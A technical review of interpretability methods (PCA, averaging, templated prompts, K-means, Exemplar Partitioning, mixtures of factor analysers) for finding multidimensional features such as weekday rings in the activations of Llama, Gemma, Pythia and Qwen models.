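An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. The ring's radius must exceed about 1.13 with 10,000 tokens and about 2.53 with 400. Both radii are small compared with the length of about 64 that the background alone gives each activation.

A ring just above the threshold would still be unrecognisable in a plot. For a single spike, the squared cosine between the direction PCA finds and the true one is

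$$\frac{1 - \gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\lambda-1)}, \qquad \gamma = p/n.$$

At a radius of 3, this is 0.90 with 10,000 tokens but 0.15 with 400. Small samples also make noise look like structure. With 400 points and no signal, the first component's measured variance is 17.6 times the true variance in any direction, so a large first component is not evidence of a feature.

The same formula shows how much a filter helps. Suppose a ring is active on one token in 5,000 and someone collects 50 million tokens. Averaged over all of them, the ring's variance along each axis is only $r^2/10{,}000$, and PCA needs a radius above 9.5 to find it. Filtering leaves 10,000 tokens and lowers the minimum to 1.13, even though it discards 99.98% of the data. (This comparison applies to PCA, which uses only variances. An SAE can exploit the fact that the feature is rare.)

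These thresholds are optimistic for a real model. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes the spiked covariance as a few signal directions added to a multiple of the identity matrix, so all background directions vary equally. In a language model, directions that encode topic or position in the text are likely to vary far more than the average direction. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) gives a rule of thumb that PCA loses the signal when the signal's largest eigenvalue is about as large as the norm of the noise matrix. Concentrating the same total noise in fewer directions increases that norm.

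PCA also ranks directions by variance. A ring of radius 2 has a variance of 3 along each of its two axes, including background variance. If 30 background directions have a variance of 10, the ring's axes rank 31st and 32nd at best, so a plot of the first three components will miss the ring. Collecting more tokens won't raise their rank.

Averaging helps with both problems. Taking the mean of $m$ activations with the same label keeps the feature's value and, if the contexts are independent, divides the background variance by $m$ in every direction. Suppose the 10,000 tokens have 100 different labels, with 100 tokens each. PCA then has only 100 points, which raises $\sqrt{p/n}$ from 0.64 to 6.4, but the background variance falls to 0.01. The condition becomes $r^2/2 > 0.064$, and the minimum radius drops from 1.13 to 0.36. The 30 strong background directions now have a variance of 0.1, well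 below the ring's.

Averaging removes only background that is unrelated to the label. If most texts that mention 1943 are about war, the mean activation for 1943 will still encode war, no matter how many texts are averaged.

### Templated prompts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues computed their reference manifolds from the activation at the last token of each templated prompt. Four of the templates were:

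| Quantity | Prompt | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | They are (age) years old. | 99 | line |
| Temperature | Today it's (number) degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | line |
| Day | It's (time) on (day) | 420 | circle |
| Colour | The hex code (code) is for the color | about 900 | paraboloid |

A "line" in the table means an open curve with two ends, so it may not be straight. For age, temperature and colour, every prompt ends in the same token, so any information about the value at that token must come from earlier in the sentence. These prompts therefore combine a template with a filter on one token type.

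Templates work with only 99 prompts because they remove most of the background. With a background variance of 1, clustering 99 prompts would find only rings with a radius above 3.6. If a template cut the variance from 1 to 0.01, the minimum radius would fall to 0.36, the same as for the 10,000 averaged tokens above.

The age template goes further and removes all random variation. It uses each age once, and the model always computes the same activation for the same prompt, so the 99 points differ only because of the number. But this also makes a curve much less surprising, because varying one number can only produce a one-parameter family of activations, which will look like a smooth curve if the model treats neighbouring ages similarly. The curve's shape is more informative than its existence, for example whether it closes into a ring, as it does for days but not for ages.

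Steering gives better evidence that the model uses these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, divided each quantity's range into 5 to 10 equal bins, and computed the centroid of each bin. They took one prompt from near the middle of the range and moved its activation in small steps from each centroid to the next. At every step they recorded the probabilities of next tokens that indicate the quantity, such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" for temperature. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

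So later layers read the quantity from this part of the activation. The experiment gives less evidence about whether the curvature matters, because the path consists of straight segments between centroids. It also shifts everything in the retained components that changes with the temperature, which may include more than one feature.

### Averages can look tidier than tokens

Templates show how a model represents a quantity in one sentence. To study quantities in more varied text, Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the activations for each value of a quantity in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, then applied PCA to the averages. They chose quantities with a natural order: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

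Bracket depth and table column each needed only one component to explain more than 90% of the variance among the means, at least in the middle and later layers. Indentation needed two or three components, and table rows needed between one and four, depending on the model. Numeric magnitude needed four or five and showed no clear order. These low counts are less impressive given how few means there were. The means for the six indentation levels, for example, span at most five dimensions.

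Bassi and Tomar warn that even when the means form a tidy line, individual tokens may not lie near it. Tokens with the same label may form several separate groups, with their mean in the empty space between them. This is a serious limitation for a method that clusters individual activations.

The bracket result shows that even the means can be misleading. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the mean for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. If one of eleven means is at least about ten times as far from the centre of the other ten as any of those ten are, the first component explains over 90% of the variance, whatever order the ten are in. The 90% figure is therefore as consistent with a binary feature for "inside brackets or not" as with a scale of depth.

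A linear classifier trained to predict depth from individual activations was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 9%. Bassi and Tomar think it learned shortcuts from the bracket characters, which correlate with depth. Keeping only one kind of bracket before averaging would remove that shortcut.

Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the leading directions contain the information. For each token, they replaced its position along the three leading directions with that of a token with a different label. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the accuracy of the indentation classifier from 0.93 to 0.43, while replacing three random directions had almost no effect. But the same replacement ruined the predictions of numeric magnitude, whose means form no ordered curve, so the test can locate information without confirming its shape.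 They acknowledge that the test also measures the effect on a classifier instead of on the model's own output.

The character-counting surface is a more detailed example, because it has thousands of labels instead of a dozen. In text with fixed line widths, models track how far along the line each token is. Gurnee and colleagues first described the resulting curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, reproduced the geometry in Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrapped each of 28 web documents at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and labeled each token with its position in the line and the line width.

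This gave about 250,000 tokens per model, which Hickok and colleagues averaged into about 2,300 means of roughly 108 tokens each. The means form a surface with two coordinates, position and width. They were testing algorithms that find the edges of a cloud of points. The algorithms gave higher scores where the surface should end, at the beginnings and ends of lines and at the narrowest and widest widths.

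Some choices depended on already knowing what to look for. Hickok and colleagues chose layer 4 by inspecting the averaged surface in five layers, and they plotted the second, third and fourth components because a few outliers dominated the first.

Hickok and colleagues found the task "much more challenging" when they ran the algorithms on individual tokens, because the unaveraged cloud has many more dimensions, the number of dimensions is unknown, and the cloud has edges other than those of the surface. When they averaged the scores by position and width, the scores were still higher at the expected edges. So individual tokens contain a trace of the surface, but the researchers needed labels to reveal it.

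A clustering algorithm has to work with those individual tokens. If the contexts were independent, a single token would have about 108 times the background variance of a mean. The real ratio is probably smaller, because the same 28 documents appear at every line width, but the difference is still large enough that a clear surface of means is little evidence that clustering would find it.

### Specifying the shape in advance

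A researcher with labels can also specify the expected shape. In supervised multi-dimensional scaling, which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced, a shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For calendar dates on a circle, the rule is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then looks for a linear map $W$ that projects the activations so that their distances match. It measures the mismatch on activations that it did not use for fitting:

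$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big( \lVert W x_i - W x_j \rVert - d_{ij} \big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance that the shape requires. A perfect match gives zero.

This avoids a weakness of PCA, which can miss a ring that lies outside the directions with the most variance. But a flexible map fitted with labels might find a shape in anything, so Tiblias and colleagues tested the method with randomised labels. For the durations of events, with a straight line as the shape, $-\log S$ (higher means a better match) was between 2.2 and 2.6 with the true labels and about 0.5 with random ones, so the method does not simply fit whatever shape it is given.

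One study compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, on prompts that describe three people and end with an unfinished question about them. A circle, either continuous or discrete, best fitted the activations for dates in all eight models. The shapes' scores were often so close that it took 500 rounds of resampling to identify the best one.

They also tested whether Llama 3.2 3B uses the subspace for dates. Adding noise to just two dimensions in the first layer made the model less accurate at answering the questions, while adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is stronger evidence than Bassi and Tomar's because the test measures the model's own answers. But like Bhalla and colleagues' steering, it shows only that the subspace matters, not the circle within it.

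Tiblias and colleagues say that their method tests hypotheses "rather than discovering entirely new ones". It is useful for checking a shape that clustering has suggested, but it can't replace the search for new shapes.

### What a filter costs

All four studies began with quantities that the researchers already expected the model to represent. The main drawback of conditioning is that researchers have to guess the category beforehand.

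A template can also create the structure that researchers find. Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B the same sentences about birthdays, followed by different questions. When the question asked for the oldest person, the activations at the last token formed a circle of dates. When it asked who was born in summer, they formed separate clusters. A researcher who tried only one question could mistake the resulting shape for the model's only representation of dates.

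The labels can have a similar effect. Tiblias and colleagues found that the models spaced time intervals roughly logarithmically, so that days, weeks, months and years were about equally far apart. But the intervals in their prompts were also spaced logarithmically, and they say this may have produced the pattern.

Keeping one token type is the filter best suited to an unsupervised search. It avoids most of this guesswork, because a program could repeat the search for every common token in the model's vocabulary. The program could find features whose values come from the context, such as nesting depth at an opening bracket, but it would miss features whose values are different words, such as the days of the week, unless it also grouped related tokens. It would also have no template or averages to reduce the background, so it would have to rely more on subtraction and clustering than it would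 with the other filters.

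## Nearest-centre clustering of activations in Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma

The simplest way to cluster raw activations is to give each cluster one centre and assign each activation to the nearest centre, as K-means does. The output is a list of points, so this method can't return the plane in which the weekdays form a ring. But researchers have run it on several models, mostly without conditioning or subtraction, and their results show what clusters of whole activations tend to contain.

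Clustering a network's activations is older than transformers. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. The clusters separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although Elman had never given the network these categories. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers clustered its word vectors and found groups that matched topics, word senses and parts of speech. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a forum post, proposes a simpler method without centres, which is to pick one activation, collect its nearest neighbours from a large dataset, and look for what the examples have in common. The post demonstrates this on a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers.

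### How much variance a single centre explains

SAEs reproduce most of the variance in a model's activations. This could be evidence that activations are sums of a few features, unless a method that doesn't assume such sums does equally well. To check this, Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, ran K-means and posted the results in *StefanHex's Shortform*. His code was last active on 11 February 2025, so he probably posted them around then.

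K-means replaces each activation with the centroid of its cluster,

$$\hat{x} = c_{k(x)}, \qquad k(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert x - c_k \rVert.$$

In SAE terms, exactly one latent fires on each token, always at the same strength. Heimersheim used Pythia-70M, a very small open model whose activations have 512 coordinates, and set the number of clusters to match the sizes of some public SAEs. With a million training tokens, K-means explained the following shares of the variance:

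| | 4,096 clusters | 16,384 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Layer 4 | 72.0% | 75.1% |

The SAEs often explained more than 90%, with many latents active on each token. Heimersheim concluded that K-means performs about as well as ordinary SAEs and worse than better ones, and that the result isn't evidence for or against SAEs. He added that the SAEs in the comparison may have been weak.

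His first version of the result was much more dramatic. It had K-means explaining up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. Joshua Engels, who led the weekday study in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, could reproduce only 60% on Pythia until he used Heimersheim's own formula, which gave 72%. Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean, which made little difference, but he had also compared two different quantities. StefanHex gives both definitions of the unexplained share:

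$$U_A = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}, \qquad U_B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. He had used $U_A$ for the clusters, while the published SAE scores used $U_B$.

The two definitions can differ widely when a few activations lie far from the mean. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 5, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The first definition gives 95% of the variance explained and the second gives 73%. Real activations may well include such outliers, because the code keeps the first token of every sequence, and in many transformers that token's activation has a far larger norm than any other. If this is true of Pythia-70M, a single centroid for first tokens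 would account for a large part of the score.

Heimersheim also mentioned that K-means explained a similar share, 70% to 85%, of the variance in random data, but warned that he hadn't checked that code and that nobody should trust the number. It can't be right for noise that varies equally in every direction. Information theory limits how well $K$ centres can represent Gaussian noise spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. The share of the variance they explain on new data is at most

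$$1 - K^{-2/d},$$

which is 3.7% for 16,384 centres in 512 dimensions. To reach 70%, the noise would have to be confined to about 16 equally strong directions. So either the code had a bug, or the random data had most of its variance in a few directions, as it would if he had copied the covariance of real activations. In the second case, the high scores on Pythia would say little about clusters and a lot about how unevenly the variance is distributed.

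Engels's check on GPT-2 gave a similar result. K-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, while an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt, an SAE with four active latents had done about as well as K-means. He asked readers to treat the numbers with caution. If they hold up, an activation's nearest centroid explains about as much variance as its four strongest latents, which is good for a single label but leaves more than twice as much variance unexplained as 32 latents do.

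One participant in the exchange doubted that clustering would work as well on larger models. Small models tend to have features tied to individual tokens, which a single cluster can capture, while an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once.

### A tree of 2,048 clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

A 2026 experiment applied K-means to a model about a hundred times larger, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenter collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, leaving out the first token of each document, and trained on a random million of them after subtracting the mean and scaling each to length 1. K-means first divided these into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two over five rounds, giving 2,048.

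Many of the 64 clusters are easy to recognise, such as those of adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns first splits into physical and abstract nouns, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. But the tree is not a reliable taxonomy. For example, the first split of a verb cluster leaves "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

To measure how coherent the clusters are, the experimenter gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token highlighted. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini identified the single-cluster set in about 97% of 500 trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the same test on latents from a 65,536-latent SAE at the same layer, it identified the single-latent set only about 79% of the time.

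The experimenter suggests that the clusters may have done better because of how the examples were selected, not because clusters are better. Both tests used the 20 best examples, but each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates and each latent had about 39. The test therefore used the best 0.01% of each cluster's examples but about the best half of each latent's, including weak activations that are often hard to interpret.

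This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The figure of 39 candidates per latent comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents. If those activations are tokens and several dozen latents fire on each, a latent has several dozen times as many candidates. The clusters also kept their advantage when they had far fewer candidates. With 2,048 clusters, each had about 5,000 candidates, yet the judge did slightly better than with 64 clusters.

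The test also favours groups that share a word. Twenty snippets that all highlight "in" are easy to tell from twenty that highlight different words, whether or not the cluster corresponds to anything the model computes with. Several clusters consist of "in": one after verbs, one in medical text and one at the start of sentences. The word seems to have one feature, which combines with various features of its context, and the clustering separated these combinations into different clusters.

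A second test replaced an activation with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid, at the original distance from the mean. In one example, the prompt ended in "import java", and the new activation used the centroid of a cluster for the "org" in Java package names. The model continued with an "org" package. In another, a centroid for the full stop at the end of a sentence made the model start a new sentence in the middle of the old one. In these two published examples, the centroids worked much like real activations. But the test replaces everything the activation encodes at once, so it can't show which feature in the centroid caused the change.

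### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a version of leader clustering, an algorithm from the 1970s. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need a fixed number of clusters, and it makes one pass over the activations as the model produces them instead of several passes.

The first step is to calibrate a centre and a distance threshold on a sample of activations. The centre $\mu$ lies along their average direction. Every activation $a$ then becomes a vector of length 1,

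$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert}.$$

Centring is necessary because residual-stream activations share a large common offset, which would otherwise make them all look alike. The method uses cosine distance, so it ignores how far an activation lies from the centre. The user sets the distance threshold by choosing a percentile $p$. At $p = 1$, about 1% of pairs of activations are closer together than the threshold.

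The clustering itself is a short loop:

1. Take the next activation and find the nearest exemplar, which is an earlier activation that serves as the fixed centre of a region.
2. If the exemplar is within the threshold, add the activation to its region.
3. Otherwise, make the activation the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a full batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new region.

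The first activation in an unoccupied area therefore permanently becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow had found that moving averages often drifted towards the overall mean, leaving a few regions that took in most of the data. An exemplar is also a real activation with a known prompt, so it is easier to inspect than an average that the model may never produce. The method still records the average of each region's members for later use.

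At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, $p = 10$ gives 203 regions and $p = 1$ gives 20,295, both much higher than the percentiles imply. At $p = 1$, about 1% of the other activations are within the threshold of a randomly chosen one, so 100 such regions would cover the data if they didn't overlap. Many regions must therefore overlap or lie in sparse areas. The dictionary may also be incomplete, because the stopping rule only requires one batch with nothing new.

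### Detecting concepts with region means

AxBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a method can recognise texts that contain a given concept, such as biographical information about a person. For each of its 500 concepts, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to pick the best region and another 72 to test it. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's exemplar or mean. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

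| Percentile $p$ | Regions | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The best result, 0.937, beats the 0.911 of SAE-A, which picks a latent from a public SAE in the same way. This comparison should favour the SAE, because AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of that SAE's latents. The result is also close to the 0.946 of classifiers trained on labelled activations. This is impressive for a method that needs no training and builds its regions from about a thousandth as many tokens as the SAE was trained on.

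Two other scores weaken the case that the clusters discover concepts, though. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains, scores 0.931. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to recognise most of the concepts, and clusters of whole activations capture vocabulary well. The dictionary with 226 regions also scores 0.889 on 500 concepts, even though many concepts must share a region, so a region can evidently separate the test texts without representing the concept they were chosen for.

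At $p = 1$, using the exemplar instead of the mean lowers the score by 0.105. An exemplar is a single activation, so it contains every other feature that was active on that token. Taking the mean averages out those other features to the extent that they vary within the region. Bassi and Tomar, and Hickok and colleagues, got the same benefit by averaging by label, whereas this method did not require labels.

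But the benchmark treats each region as a single direction. It doesn't test the regions' boundaries or how points are arranged inside them, so the score isn't evidence for or against multidimensional features.

The regions keep a fair amount of the information in the activations. Rumbelow described each text by the share of its tokens in each region and trained linear classifiers on these shares to predict labels such as profession, sentiment and news topic. Classifiers trained on the averaged activations had an accuracy of 95.9%. The region-based classifiers reached 82% of that accuracy with 203 regions and 90.5% of it with 20,295 regions. With 20,295 regions, accuracy was therefore about 86.8%, and the classifiers made roughly three times as many errors as those trained on the averaged activations.

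### What changes when the order changes

The first activation in each region becomes its exemplar, so processing the same activations in a different order produces different regions. Rumbelow built five dictionaries with different orderings at each of three percentiles, matched their regions one to one, and measured each region's stability by the cosine similarity between the matched means.

A single dictionary is enough to predict which regions will be stable. For a region $C_i$, let the coherence $c_i$ be the length of the average of its members' unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. The statistic

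$$D_i = \log_{10}\!\big( |C_i|\, c_i^2 \big)$$

is high for regions with many members that agree. Its rank correlation with stability is about 0.68 at all three percentiles. The fifth of regions with the highest $D_i$ had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, and the fifth with the lowest had 0.59 to 0.62. Even a similarity of 0.81 is an angle of 36 degrees, so the matched regions are recognisably similar but not the same. Most of the correlation comes from size alone, since the logarithm of the member count correlates at 0.62 to 0.65. Filtering by $D_i$ would therefore remove mainly the small regions, which is where a rare feature like the days of the week is likely to be.

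Rumbelow also compared regions with SAE latents at layer 12. She collected the 100 highest-scoring tokens for every region and every latent, then measured the overlap between sets with an $F_1$ score, which here is the fraction of tokens they share. The share of regions with a strong match ($F_1$ above 0.5) was highest in the dictionary with 203 regions, at about one in five. Even the dictionary with 20,295 regions had strong matches for only 6.7% of the latents.

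A low overlap suggests that the two methods divide up the activations quite differently, but she cautions that it doesn't mean either method misses the other's concepts. The difference is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for features that SAEs miss, though a region without a matching latent could be a new feature or an arbitrary combination of known ones.

### Secret words in fine-tuned Gemma models

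Exemplar Partitioning did particularly well when Rumbelow combined it with a filter on token type. The test used 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. She kept only the activations at two fixed formatting tokens that open each reply, and looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original.

To interpret a region, she ranked the model's vocabulary by similarity to the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, some region had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those it ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words. The method failed for "rock" and "salt".

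This is a good demonstration of conditioning. The tokens are always the same two, so their identity can't determine the regions, and the original model acts as a control for the topic of the conversation. The remaining variation depends strongly on the secret. The count of 17 still needs some care, because Rumbelow chose the best region in each model after looking for the known word. A rule that checked only the two regions with the largest excess of fine-tuned activations found the word in 13 models. Each secret is also a single fixed value, so the test requires finding a point, which nearest-centre clustering can do.

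### Seven weekdays times twenty topics

A quantity with several values is much harder, because a cluster of whole activations represents a combination of features. Suppose that an activation at a weekday token is the sum of two parts,

$$x = u_d + t_s,$$

where $u_d$ is one of seven points on the weekday ring and $t_s$ is one of 20 vectors for the topic of the text. If day and topic are independent, the activations occupy $7 \times 20 = 140$ distinct points. K-means with 140 clusters can find all of them: Monday in sports news, Monday in politics, Tuesday in sports news, and so on. None of the 140 cells is the weekday circle. None of them is even Monday.

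Using fewer clusters doesn't solve the problem. Twenty clusters will tend to separate the topics if the topics differ more than the days do, and seven can separate the days if the days differ more, but neither result shows the ring. A sparse dictionary can represent all 140 combinations with only 27 latents, one for each day and one for each topic. Adding a third independent feature with ten values raises the number of combinations to 1,400 and the number of latents to 37.

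The 140 centroids still contain the ring, as 20 shifted copies of the same heptagon. PCA on the centroids could recover it without labels if it is large enough. If the ring has radius $r$ and lies perpendicular to the topic vectors, which are perpendicular to one another and have length $s$, then the variance is $r^2/2$ along each of the ring's axes and $s^2/20$ along each of the topics' axes. The ring's axes are therefore the first two principal components if $r$ is more than about a third of $s$. PCA on the activations themselves would also work, but averaging within cells removes background noise, which helps when the ring is faint.

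Without conditioning, however, K-means is unlikely to produce these cells. If weekday tokens make up one token in 5,000 and get clusters roughly in proportion to their number, a dictionary of 16,384 clusters would have about three for all seven days. A dictionary would need about 700,000 clusters to have 140 for weekdays.

Rumbelow describes the same growth when discussing the method's limitations. Coarse regions group activations that share their strongest feature, and finer regions split along weaker and weaker features, so the number of regions multiplies at each step. In her example, the regions for colour words might separate first by colour, then by the language of the sentence, and then by grammatical role, without ever isolating language or grammar.

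She tested this on last-token activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 prompts that each contained a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour, such as "40 (blue) red". At a coarse setting, the method returned three regions, one for each final colour. At finer settings, it separated the six ordered pairs of colours almost perfectly, with seven regions and an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. This index measures agreement between two groupings and is 1 when they are identical. No setting produced a region for "blue in brackets". Even finer settings only split up the pairs, and with 29 regions the index fell to 0.46.

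In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. It never got its own region, but it split the regions for red and blue. A feature that is always in the background would also appear as unexplained subdivisions of other regions. The position on a weekday ring may well be such a feature.

The toy experiment also hints at a remedy, which is to use the full list of distances to the exemplars. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always corresponded to the final colour and the second nearest to the colour in brackets, so the distances keep information that is lost when an activation is assigned to one region. Rumbelow points out that being close to two exemplars is still not a decomposition into a sum of two features.

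Further evidence of the mixing comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether an intervention can change one attribute while preserving others. The 203-region dictionary scored 0.49 for leaving other attributes alone but only 0.06 for changing the intended one. A finer dictionary might do better, but Rumbelow reports no RAVEL scores for one.

When Rumbelow announced the method online, a commenter raised much the same objection. One region might contain activations combining happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another might contain activations combining happiness with delicious food. Both regions would separate happiness from sadness, but neither would be the subspace for happiness. The commenter thought finding such subspaces was the main reason to cluster without labels. Supervised methods that need few resources already exist for only finding examples of a concept or a direction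 for steering.

Rumbelow replied that the model might really have two representations of happiness, and that requiring a single one could make the result look better to people without describing what the model does. Because nobody knows the true features of a large model, she prefers causal tests. She called her own results so far interesting but not conclusive. She also defended unsupervised methods, arguing that a labelled dataset for a concept like harmfulness will miss the kinds of harm its designers didn't think of.

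The possibility she describes is real, but the method still has the product problem. Exemplar Partitioning splits happiness into two regions whether the model has one representation or two, so the split isn't evidence for either. Comparing centroids could help to decide. If the model adds the same happiness vector in both contexts, the difference between happy and sad centroids should be nearly the same in sunny scenes as in scenes about food. For weekdays, the difference between the Monday and Tuesday centroids should be the same in every topic. Neither the Qwen experiment nor Rumbelow's paper includes such a comparison.

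The other option is to give each cluster a plane as well as a centre. The 140 cells would then merge into 20 clusters, one for each topic, each containing a complete weekday ring.

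## Mixtures of local subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B

The mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1996, gives each cluster both a centre and a subspace. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 components each. Of the large-scale experiments on language models, theirs comes closest to subspace clustering of raw activations. They fitted the large mixtures without conditioning or subtraction, so the results also show how well the clustering step works on its own.

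### A centroid, a subspace and noise

Factor analysis began in psychology, as *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) recounts, as a way to explain many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. Applied to an activation, it assumes

$$x = \mu + Wz + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centroid, and the columns of $W$, called loadings, span the subspace. The vector $z$ holds the activation's coordinates in that subspace. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent across the activation's coordinates, so its covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal. Adding the two sources of variation gives a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $WW^{\top} + \Psi$.

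A mixture has $K$ of these components. Each has its own centroid $\mu_k$, loadings $W_k$ and weight $\pi_k$, while all of them share the same noise. The density of an activation is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi.$$

Training raises the average of $\log p(x)$ by gradient descent, which adjusts the centroids and the subspaces together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an activation came from component $k$:

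$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

The coordinates within the component follow from the fact that $z$ and $x$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $W_k^{\top}$. The expected value of $z$ given $x$ is

$$\hat z_k = W_k^{\top} C_k^{-1}(x - \mu_k) = \big(I + W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W_k\big)^{-1} W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}(x - \mu_k).$$

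The second form is much cheaper. With ten loadings it inverts a 10-by-10 matrix, where the first would invert a 4,096-by-4,096 one for Llama. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k\big).$$

When one component has nearly all the probability, only two terms remain. The centroid locates the region, and the offset locates the activation within it.

### How the mixture differs from K-subspaces

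The relation to K-subspaces is easiest to see in a special case. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let the loadings of component $k$ be perpendicular, with lengths $s_j$ along unit vectors $u_j$. Up to a constant, $-2\log$ of the component's weighted likelihood is

$$\sum_j \frac{\big(u_j \cdot (x-\mu_k)\big)^2}{s_j^2 + \sigma^2} \;+\; \frac{d_k(x)^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; \log\det C_k \;-\; 2\log \pi_k,$$

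where $d_k(x)$ is the distance from the activation to the component's subspace. K-subspaces uses only this distance. The mixture turns into K-subspaces if every centroid is at the origin, all components have equal weights and loading lengths, and the noise shrinks to zero.

The centroids are a clear improvement because each subspace passes through its own $\mu_k$ instead of the origin, so a weekday ring needs two dimensions wherever its centre is. The sum over $j$ also penalises points that lie in the subspace but far from the centroid, so a component covers a bounded region rather than an infinite plane as in K-subspaces.

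Noise also changes the reconstruction. K-subspaces keeps the whole projection, but the mixture keeps only the fraction $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\sigma^2)$ of the activation's offset from the centroid along $u_j$. It therefore discards most of the offset in directions that are weaker than the noise.

The soft assignment probabilities $\rho_k(x)$ add up to one and measure uncertainty about which single component an activation belongs to. They don't represent the activation as a sum of several components. The uncertainty is also usually small. If the expression above differs by 20 between two components, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and such differences should be common with thousands of coordinates.

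The mixture therefore still assumes one subspace per activation. If 20 features are active on a token, the one component assigned to its activation has to represent them all with its centroid and loadings, or treat them as noise.

### Twelve mixtures and their reconstruction error

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, one for each combination of size (1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components), model and layer (6 and 18 in Gemma, 8 and 22 in Llama). Every component had ten loadings. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. This gave the largest mixtures about 3,000 activations per component.

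The initial centroids came from K-means on a random sample of four million activations, and the loadings were initialized randomly. Like K-subspaces, the mixture is sensitive to its initialization. Using randomly chosen activations as the initial centroids took slightly fewer steps than using K-means (about 26,000 instead of 28,000) but gave a worse likelihood. Centroids drawn at random, without using the data, took about 39,000 steps and often led to poor solutions.

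The mean squared error on Wikipedia text shows how much the subspaces add to the centroids:

| | SAE | K-means, 1,000 | MFA, 1,000 | K-means, 32,000 | MFA, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 | 1.098 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 | 5.430 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
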